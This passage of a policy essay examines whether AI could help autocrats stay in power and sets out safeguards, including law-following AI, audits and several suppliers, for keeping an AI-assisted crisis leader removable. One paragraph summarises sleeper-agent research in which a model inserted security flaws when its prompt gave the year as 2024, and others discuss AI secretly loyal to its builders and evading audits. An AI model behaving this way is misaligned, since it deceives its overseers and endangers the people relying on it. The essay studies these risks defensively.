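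Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares Forethought's worry that AI could free autocrats from "the need to have humans carry out their orders". Truex quotes Amodei's essay in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*

Something like this has begun on a small scale. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments were hiring fewer officers a year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. A desk officer may also be less likely to refuse an order than a marine facing a crowd in Manila, because he approves names on a screen without meeting the people.

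Requiring a person to approve each decision may not help much. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that human oversight meant little where the people using a system did not follow the rules for checking it. An official who has to review three hundred flagged names in a morning will probably approve nearly all of them. AI can therefore make officials refuse less often long before it replaces them.

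Iran's government survived a much larger test in January 2026, when millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. It had already installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them, and the cameras did not prevent the uprising. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It did not need robots to put down the uprising because it found enough people willing to shoot, including foreigners with fewer ties to the protesters.

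Refusal to obey orders has brought down several rulers, but it is therefore an unreliable protection even now. Armed robots that obeyed one man would remove that protection, though he would still need people to maintain them. He would need far fewer maintenance workers than the Stasi had employees, so he could pay them very well, which under selectorate theory would give them good reason to stay loyal. But a single unhappy engineer could do him more damage than many border guards could.

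### Insiders who plot

Insiders carried out more than two-thirds of the removals that Svolik counted, so a ruler who wants to stay in power has most to gain from stopping insider plots. There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI helps him stop them. Researchers can count protests and prisoners, but they may never learn of a plot that the ruler's software uncovers in time.

There are good reasons to expect some effect. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that automated surveillance could reduce a government's reliance on human watchers, whose interests may differ from its own. False alarms are also less of a problem for a ruler who only needs to watch his own elite. Suppose five of his 500 most senior people are plotting. A system that is 99% accurate would probably catch all five and wrongly accuse about five others, so half of its alarms would be real, compared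 with one in a hundred in the earlier example of the general population.

But a ruler who scanned the same 500 people every month would get about sixty false accusations a year, if the mistakes fell on different people each time. If he acted on all of them, he would lose more than one loyal commander or minister a week, and the rest would soon see that loyalty did not protect them. Even a cautious general might then think a coup was safer than waiting. Plotters would also learn to evade surveillance, for example by leaving their phones at home.

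Someone also has to run the AI system. Whoever decides which alarms reach the ruler can hide a plot, including his own, or invent one to get rid of a rival. The head of Park Chung-hee's own intelligence service killed him. The ruler could use a second AI system to watch the people who run the first, but he would have to worry about whoever ran the second. He escapes this problem only if he can trust the AI itself.

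### Rulers who are misinformed

Mao did not know how much grain China had, and Ceaușescu did not know what the crowd in Bucharest thought of him. AI could help far more with measuring grain than with judging public opinion. A ruler could use satellite images to estimate a harvest without relying on officials, much as Martinez used night-time lights to check dictators' growth figures. If he wanted the truth, such checks might help him avoid a disaster like the Great Leap Forward. But he would still have to accept the results, and Mao refused to accept his defence minister's warning.

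People's opinions are much harder to measure, because people change what they say when they know the government is listening. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make this worse. A model learns from what frightened people write and censors do not delete, so its forecasts may simply confirm the regime's ideology. Democracies have biased AI systems too, but people whom a system treats unfairly can complain in public or go to court, which gives the government a chance to discover the error.

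In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), one of the three later admitted that the essay's arguments were better described as "plausibility claims". He pointed readers to Eddie Yang, a political scientist who had tested a similar idea with data.

A model learns to recognise forbidden posts from examples, but repression stops people from writing them. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, and tested it with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. The loss of accuracy was larger during crises, when people say what they really think and a regime most needs its censors. More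 data did not easily fix the problem, although data from freer countries helped.

Yang's results may already understate what AI can do, because language models have improved greatly since 2023 and a good one can often work out a new pun or euphemism from context without many examples. But in March, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) found that AI had still not replaced human censors. Software screens posts first, and people decide the doubtful cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, adds that posts from foreign platforms are only partly useful for training, because people inside China use a different coded language.

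A censored model can also fail at harmless tasks. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that she had been using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to plan a family visit to the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, the app deleted the whole conversation, including the information about the visit. Censorship would cause a more serious problem for a planning ministry that relied on a model unable to discuss the famine of 1959.

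People also decide what goes into the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials have a reason to suppress alerts if Beijing punishes them for unrest, and that companies selling surveillance software have a reason to exaggerate how well it works. A ruler may trust the resulting numbers more than the same claims from a nervous official because they come from a computer.

AI should make rulers better informed about things that satellites and sensors can measure, but not much better informed about loyalty, though it could easily make them more confident about both.

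### Death and succession

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes how Chinese platforms suppressed discussion of the exchange. One man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on the messaging app WeChat, but it vanished from his phone and never arrived. No treatment can yet keep a ruler alive to 150, so the practical question is what happens to his regime when he dies.

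The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is what has saved the world from permanent totalitarianism, meaning rule that tries to control almost every part of life. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether the regimes were short-lived because of the system itself or just by luck.

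Caplan argues, in extracts published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, that a totalitarian regime faces a dilemma over its future leaders. To last, it needs successors who believe in it as firmly as the founder did. If they learn how people live in freer countries, they may lose faith. If the regime shuts out foreign influence to prevent this, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. The dilemma would disappear if no free countries were left. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the problem of succession and about moves towards a world government. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more.

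This seems to conflict with the finding by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz that most regimes survive a dictator's death. But Caplan is mainly describing a change in what the regime does. The Soviet Union outlived Stalin by 38 years, and the Communist Party still governs China, yet both regimes became much less murderous within a few years of Stalin's and Mao's deaths. North Korea is harder for his theory to explain. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, a free and very rich country, yet he kept his grandfather's system.

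Naming an heir also endangers the heir. Prospect magazine describes being Mao's nominated successor as one of the most dangerous jobs in China around 1970. Liu Shaoqi died in prison and Lin Biao in a plane crash. Deng Xiaoping later set term limits to make successions orderly, but Xi has removed them.

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how an AI system might let a ruler do without an heir. Lock-in means that a regime or its values can no longer be changed for a very long time. A constitution is a poor way to achieve it, because later generations reinterpret the words or stop caring about them. The paper argues that AI that could match people at all intellectual work would make much more durable lock-in possible.

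The ruler would first have AI systems learn his goals in detail, perhaps by questioning him for years. He would store many copies of those systems in different places. Computers can compare copies and repair any that have changed, so the goals need not drift as human beliefs do. After his death, AI systems would run the army, the police and the government according to those goals. In situations he had never considered, they could consult an unaltered copy of the system that had known him best. They could also check one another for changes and restore an earlier version if they found any. An institution like this might pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided nobody outside it was strong enough to interfere.

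Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue only that this would be feasible. It requires AI that reliably does what its owner intends, which researchers do not yet know how to guarantee. Comparing copies protects against damage but not against a mistake that all the copies share, such as a slight misunderstanding of what the ruler wanted, and he would not be there to correct it.

A strongman might not want an AI system that could govern without him. While he was alive, it would be as dangerous to him as a named heir, because anyone who gained control of it would no longer need him. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing careers, says that lasting totalitarianism would require a regime to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. It doubts that this whole sequence is likely, because several unlikely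 things would have to happen in turn.

### Foreign rivals

Caplan's dilemma assumes that a closed country falls behind. AI might change that, because it can do research without the exposure to foreign news that can cause human researchers to lose faith in the regime. Some evidence suggests that repression and innovation can already go together. Chinese AI firms that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the regime's spending on control helped advance the technology that keeps it in power.

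They studied a single industry in which the government was a rich and eager customer, so the result may not hold for the economy as a whole. China also had access to foreign science and markets throughout, which a truly closed country would not have. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a handful of firms, most prominently Nvidia, dominate the production of advanced chips, which gives the governments that can block exports some power over everyone else.

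Falling behind could also become more dangerous. At the pace of progress that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers possible, falling two years behind would be like falling twenty years behind today. An autocrat who developed advanced AI first might become impossible to defeat, but might be unable to defend the regime if a rival did so first.

AI will not stop a ruler from starting foolish wars. A model trained to agree with Saddam Hussein would not have corrected him any more than his officials did, and its briefings would have been much more convincing.

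### The ruler's new adviser

In the earlier example of two advisers, a ruler had to choose between an able man who might betray him and a loyal one who missed more plots. AI seems to offer both ability and loyalty. Suppose an AI adviser spots 90% of plots, like the able man, and has a 5% chance of betraying the ruler, like the loyal one. If the chance of a plot is 20%, the ruler survives 93% of the time with the AI, compared with 87% with the loyal man and 69% with the able one.

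But "betrayal" here must include anything that could make the AI act against him. A foreign intelligence service might hack it, training might have given it goals that nobody intended, or the company or engineers that built it might have made it secretly loyal to themselves. If the combined chance of these is more than about 11%, the ruler would be safer with the loyal man. Few rulers could estimate that chance, because most can't check a model's code or training, and the people who can are the ones they need to worry about.

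A ruler can also watch a human adviser's face, threaten his family or play him off against a colleague, but none of this works on software. Human advisers also usually fail one at a time. If the same model advises the president, reads the generals' messages and directs the police robots, a single flaw or intruder could turn it against him in all three roles at once. He could buy systems from several makers and have them check one another, as careful rulers have done with their secret services. That would be slower and more expensive, and it would bring back some of the rivalry he hoped to avoid by using AI.

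A dictator in a small country will probably have to buy his AI from abroad. He may then need the goodwill of a foreign company or government more than he ever needed that of his generals.

### How much longer might a ruler last?

A rough calculation shows which of these weaknesses matters most. Suppose that in any year a ruler has a 3% chance of losing power to a coup and a 1% chance each of losing it to a revolt, to foreign defeat or through his own death. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Added together, they give a yearly risk, r, of 6%. If the risk never changes, the median length of rule is the number of years, n, after which he has an even chance of still being in power:

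(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln (1 − r)

| What AI changes | Yearly risk | Median rule | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 11 years | 5% |
| Cuts revolt by 80% | 5.2% | 13 years | 7% |
| Removes death | 5% | 14 years | 8% |
| Cuts coups by 80% | 3.6% | 19 years | 16% |
| Cuts coups and revolt by 80% | 2.8% | 24 years | 24% |
| Cuts coups and revolt by 80% and removes death | 1.8% | 38 years | 40% |

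The ruler's median time in power more than triples between the top and bottom rows. Most of that increase depends on the assumption that AI prevents four out of five coups, and there is hardly any evidence for it. The Chinese studies are about unrest among citizens, where AI and cameras halved the effect of protest-friendly weather. Even if they also halved the risk of revolt, and changed nothing else, the ruler would gain only about one year in power.

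Removing the risk of natural death adds only about two years to his rule when coups are common, because a coup will probably remove him first. Once coups and revolts are rare, it adds fourteen. The table also understates the importance of death, because its yearly risk of 1% is about right for a man in his late fifties, but by the age of 80 the risk is closer to 6%. Someone who took power at 60 would be 98 after 38 years, so the last row is plausible only if medicine improves enormously or AI keeps governing in his name.

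In that last row, foreign defeat accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. If bad advice led the ruler into more wars and doubled the risk of defeat to 2%, his median time in power would fall from 38 years back to 24. The risks probably affect one another in other ways too. A ruler who feels safe from his generals may treat the public worse, and if the public cannot protest, he may not learn of a problem until his generals act on it.

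Lasting for decades also falls far short of lock-in. To have an even chance of surviving for a thousand years, a regime would need to keep its total yearly risk of falling to about 0.07%, less than a tenth of the assumed risk of foreign defeat alone. A regime with serious foreign rivals could hardly get the risk that low, however well it controlled its own people, which is why Caplan worries so much about world government.

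### Which weaknesses AI reduces

AI already makes it harder for citizens to organise, at least where the government has good records, many cameras and a capable police force. It also lets a regime do some of its watching and censoring with fewer staff. Both effects are moderate, and people find ways round them.

AI might one day reduce the dangers a ruler faces from soldiers who refuse orders, insiders who plot and succession. These changes would matter far more than what AI can do for him now, but each depends on technology that no ruler has, above all AI that he can trust completely. A ruler who relied on AI for these purposes before it was trustworthy could lose power as a result.

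AI may leave a ruler more ignorant of what people really think, and so more likely to start a war he cannot win. It also adds a danger that Mussolini and Marcos never faced, because someone else may control the system that keeps the ruler in power.

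## How a crisis leader who uses AI could be kept removable

A dictator who relies on AI has to worry about who else controls it. A democracy can deliberately make a crisis leader dependent in the same way. For example, the coordinator in the payments crisis could work through AI systems, with parliament, the courts and the suppliers each controlling something those systems need. He could then act within minutes, but would lose the means to act on the day parliament dismissed him.

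| Safeguard | Which power it checks | Who enforces it | How a determined leader could undo it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers that expire | Staying on after the crisis | The legislature | Declare a new emergency, or stop members from meeting | None at first, then a vote every few weeks |
| Government AI that obeys the law | Giving unlawful orders | Builders and testers, with judges for disputes | Change the law or install another model | Seconds, or hours after a mistaken refusal |
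| Several suppliers | Control of every system through one company | Procurement officials and the legislature | Drop the suppliers that refuse | Mostly extra work before the crisis |
| Strong AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Hiding what government systems do | Those bodies themselves | Withhold records or cut budgets | Very little |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Covert control of an AI system | Independent testers | Pick friendly testers, or swap the model after the test | Weeks, before anyone uses the system |
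| Whistleblower protection | Abuses that only insiders can see | Courts and inspectors | Replace staff with AI or prosecute leakers | None |
| Developers' own rules | Using AI to seize power | The developer | Put pressure on the developer or use another model | Seconds, or longer after a mistaken refusal |

### Powers that switch themselves off

An expiry date achieves little if the coordinator's systems keep running after it, as the monitoring does in Rozenshtein's example. Lawmakers could instead make his control of the systems end by default. Banks and agencies would set up their computers to accept his commands only with a digital credential that expires with his mandate. An office that answers to parliament would issue the credentials. In the payments crisis, they would need newer cryptography than the banks use, since the attacker can forge credentials that rely on the old kind.

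Suddenly cutting off the AI systems could leave the country undefended during an attack. They could instead keep blocking known attacks but accept no new orders and collect no new data. The law would also have to treat a second emergency over the same threat as a renewal of the first, or the coordinator could return the next day with a new mandate.

### Government AI that refuses unlawful orders

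Many officials will refuse an illegal order. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that US government employees have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and may face prosecution under a later president if they comply. They also have consciences. AI systems have none of these incentives by default, and their builders will probably optimise them to obey.

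The proposed remedy is law-following AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and argues that developers should design them to obey human laws. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) summarizes the proposal, such agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, and would put obeying the law above their other goals. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before a government gives agents any power, it should verify that they obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to.

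Deciding what the law requires is hard when lawyers disagree. If the AI accepts whatever the executive's lawyers say, a leader needs only compliant lawyers to get an unlawful order carried out. But an AI that waits for a court each time would be too slow to use in a crisis. A workable rule might let the coordinator overrule the AI's refusal by personally signing the order, which would then go straight to a duty judge. A few kinds of order, such as those to arrest legislators or close newspapers, would stay blocked until the judge had ruled.

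Judicial review of the AI's refusals need not take long. Suppose the coordinator's AI handles 2,000 orders on the first day and wrongly refuses 1% of them. If a judge needs half an hour for each of those 20 cases, five judges can clear them in two hours. That delay could still do serious harm if one of the orders would have stopped the attack from spreading, so the coordinator needs the power to overrule most refusals immediately.

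O'Keefe and his co-authors warn that government AI could act so fast, and on such a scale, that courts could not stop an unlawful action in time, and people would have to seek compensation afterwards. They ask whether engineers could build government AI to comply automatically with court orders. That would help only if the order came in time, so it would also be sensible to require a short delay before any action that is hard to reverse and affects, say, 10,000 people.

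Law-following AI protects much better against coups than against democratic backsliding. It would refuse to help soldiers arrest a cabinet. But nearly everything Orbán's government did to Hungary's courts and media was lawful at the time, so an AI system that followed Hungarian law perfectly would have helped draft the necessary documents.

### Checking what the systems do

Much of what the public knows about government abuses comes from insiders who talked. O'Keefe and his co-authors cite the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq as examples. Engineers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal is still worthwhile, but it achieves less as fewer people see what the government does.

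One idea on their list of research questions is AI that reports suspected abuses to Congress on its own. This is attractive but risky. A foreign spy might trick such a system into sending him secrets, and legislators would learn to ignore it if it often raised false alarms. It would be safer to send its reports only to a committee with security clearance, and to give human staff an anonymous way to reach the same committee.

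The committee would then need AI about as strong as the coordinator's to make sense of what it received, because his AI might produce millions of log entries in a week, far more than parliamentary staff could read. In August 2025 Anthropic and the US government's purchasing agency announced a deal to supply the company's government models to all three branches. That is the right sort of access, but the agency belongs to the executive. A legislature that gets its AI through the executive could lose it in a quarrel unrelated to the legislature, so it should have its own contract and budget.

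Auditors also need to know whether anyone has tampered with the AI itself. Forethought recommends examining the models, their training data and their training code. It considers leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, so a developer should not be the only one to audit its own work. It also cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Researchers trained one such model to write sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

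An auditor who didn't think to change the date would have passed that model. Passing an audit therefore makes a secret loyalty less likely but can't rule it out, especially if the developer is far ahead of its auditors. A leader could also have a clean model tested and then install a different one. Auditors can guard against that fairly easily by computing a digital fingerprint of the model they tested and comparing it with the fingerprint of the model in use. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file.

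### Several suppliers

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several independent providers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Having several suppliers protects well against a flaw or secret loyalty in one company's model. Whether it also protects against a bad order depends on how the government uses their models.

Suppose there are five suppliers, and each would independently refuse to help with a given abuse 70% of the time. If the leader can give the whole job to any supplier that agrees, he is blocked only 17% of the time. If each supplier controls a separate part of the system and he needs at least three of them, he is blocked 84% of the time. Buying from five interchangeable companies may therefore make it easier to find a compliant one. Dividing control among them is slower and harder to maintain, so it makes more sense for armed robots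 than for payroll software.

### What developers' documents forbid

Some developers have written rules against their AI models helping people seize power. The general rule in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, is that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critical article in the California Law Review, quotes the document's comparison with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. A hard constraint, which no instruction can change, prohibits Claude from helping with the most extreme seizures of power.

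In the late-2025 version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes.

These rules would help most against a plotter who needs a model that anyone can buy to do a great deal of work. They are weaker against a head of government, partly because Claude usually cannot verify who is giving it instructions, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an aspiring strongman can describe each task as routine administration. The constitution also covers Anthropic's general-access models, whereas a government is a likely buyer of specialised models, some of which do not fully fit the constitution.

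A developer can also change its rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make Anthropic's constitution hard to amend, since everyone is still learning what works. That is reasonable, but it means the safeguard lasts only as long as the company wants it. *Three Ways to Make Claude's Constitution Better* says the document leaves unclear exactly how Claude should act if the people in charge of it are illegitimate, such as a group that has stolen the model. An article in Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to issue a constitution at all. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and may disagree with them about which uses of power are legitimate.

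### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of War had used Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025 on terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for.

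Those two uses would be especially valuable to a strongman, who could use one to replace soldiers who might refuse to fire and the other to find his opponents. But the limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Department used its models.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, so it had to challenge the designation in two courts.

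In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic had no back door into models the Department was already using. She also thought it odd that the government had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. She added that the Department was free to buy its AI from another company.

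On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Under this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk without bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority did not find the lack of a back door decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Department cannot use old versions indefinitely. It also rejected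 the free-speech claim, holding that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

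The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2018 law defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law Lin applied. Both rulings were in force in the autumn. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

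### Who should be able to refuse?

The government's worry is serious. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may supply a critical system and keep control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. He cited a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation; Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. In the payments crisis, if a supplier withdrew its model on the second night because its chief executive disliked the coordinator's methods, the banks could stay closed for days, and voters would have no way to remove that chief executive.

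The opposite worry is that a government can exclude or compel any supplier that says no. A refusal then delays an abuse only until the government finds another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns. The threat of losing other customers also matters, because a company that can afford to give up one contract may not be able to afford a ban on working with any defence contractor. Companies that have watched this happen to a competitor will be less likely to refuse, so the five-supplier calculation's assumption that suppliers decide independently would no longer hold.

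Much of the disagreement would be easier to resolve if the law treated a supplier's refusing a use in advance differently from its stopping the software during an operation. A commander can plan around an advance refusal but not a sudden stop. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The Department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests how disruptive a sudden withdrawal would be. A fair rule might require suppliers to state their limits openly and keep the service running during a handover. In return, the government could end the contract but could not punish the company further.

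The two limits would be better set by an act of Congress than by a company's terms. The uses they prohibit would then fall outside "all lawful uses" whichever supplier the government chose, and officials would answer to judges instead of a company. Someone who trusts neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could support such a law. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's contract may be one of the few limits on these uses, and the September ruling makes it a weak one.

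### Could the leader remove the safeguards?

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone. One example it gives is terms of service that a developer enforces through technology. The Pentagon dispute casts some doubt on that example, since a government can stop using the developer's AI. Forethought argues more persuasively that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw an easy opportunity, so safeguards that make it hard may deter them.

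Removing a safeguard also takes time and attracts attention, which could help with Svolik's problem of allies who let the first small power grabs pass. Parliament could list in advance a few acts, such as replacing the auditors or installing an untested model, that would automatically end the coordinator's mandate. His colleagues would then only need to know that he had done one of these things, without having to agree on whether he had gone too far.

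None of the seven safeguards works if one person controls them all, as when the coordinator appoints the auditors, issues the credentials and chooses the judges.

### The payments crisis from the first hour to day 60

Suppose that a year before the payments crisis began, parliament passed the law that lets the central bank disconnect compromised networks for 72 hours. In the first hour of the crisis, the bank's software detects forged payments and disconnects two networks, so nobody has needed a coordinator yet.

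By the sixth hour, it is clear that the attacker can forge signatures at most of the banks. The cabinet appoints a coordinator for seven days and recalls parliament, which can dismiss him at any time by a simple majority. He receives credentials, along with AI agents from two suppliers whose models independent auditors tested months ago. Every order goes into a log that he cannot edit, and parliament's audit office gets a copy.

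On the second day he orders a third network shut down. One of the agents warns that hospitals use it to pay their staff, so he waits two hours while the hospitals switch to another. That evening he tries to freeze the accounts of a campaign group that has criticised him, saying it is spreading panic. The agents refuse because his mandate covers networks, not individual customers' accounts. He signs the order himself, which sends it to a judge, who strikes it down within the hour.

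Parliament meets on day 7 and easily extends his mandate to day 30, since most payments are still down. On day 12 he asks for a system to scan private messages for signs of the attackers. One supplier refuses, so he gives the work to the other. The log alerts a parliamentary committee to the change, but its members argue for four days before suspending the scanning, and by then the system has scanned millions of messages. Requiring approval first would have prevented this, but it would also have delayed the search if the messages had contained a real lead.

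On day 20 an engineer tells the audit office that the coordinator's staff have copied payment records to a computer outside the logged system. The auditors use their own AI to trace the copies overnight. The coordinator says the copies were a backup, which may be true, and the auditors have them moved to a system they can inspect.

The law requires a 60% majority, or 240 of parliament's 400 members, to extend the mandate beyond day 30. The leader gets 262 votes, partly because nine in ten payments now go through. Some of those votes come from opposition members who insist on a permanent ban on scanning messages.

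Extending the coordinator's powers beyond day 60 takes a two-thirds majority, or 267 votes. He says a second attack is coming but the evidence is too secret to publish. Six members with security clearance examine it with help from the audit office's AI, and four find it weak. The extension gets 231 votes and fails. His credentials expire at midnight, and the central bank takes over the systems that block known attacks.

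The four members could be wrong. If a second attack comes, the central bank can disconnect networks for another 72 hours while parliament meets, and the country may lose some hours that an experienced coordinator would have saved. If the coordinator refuses to leave, the banks' computers will reject his commands and the AI agents will treat him as a private citizen. He would have to persuade police officers and bank engineers in person, and they would all know his authority had ended at midnight.
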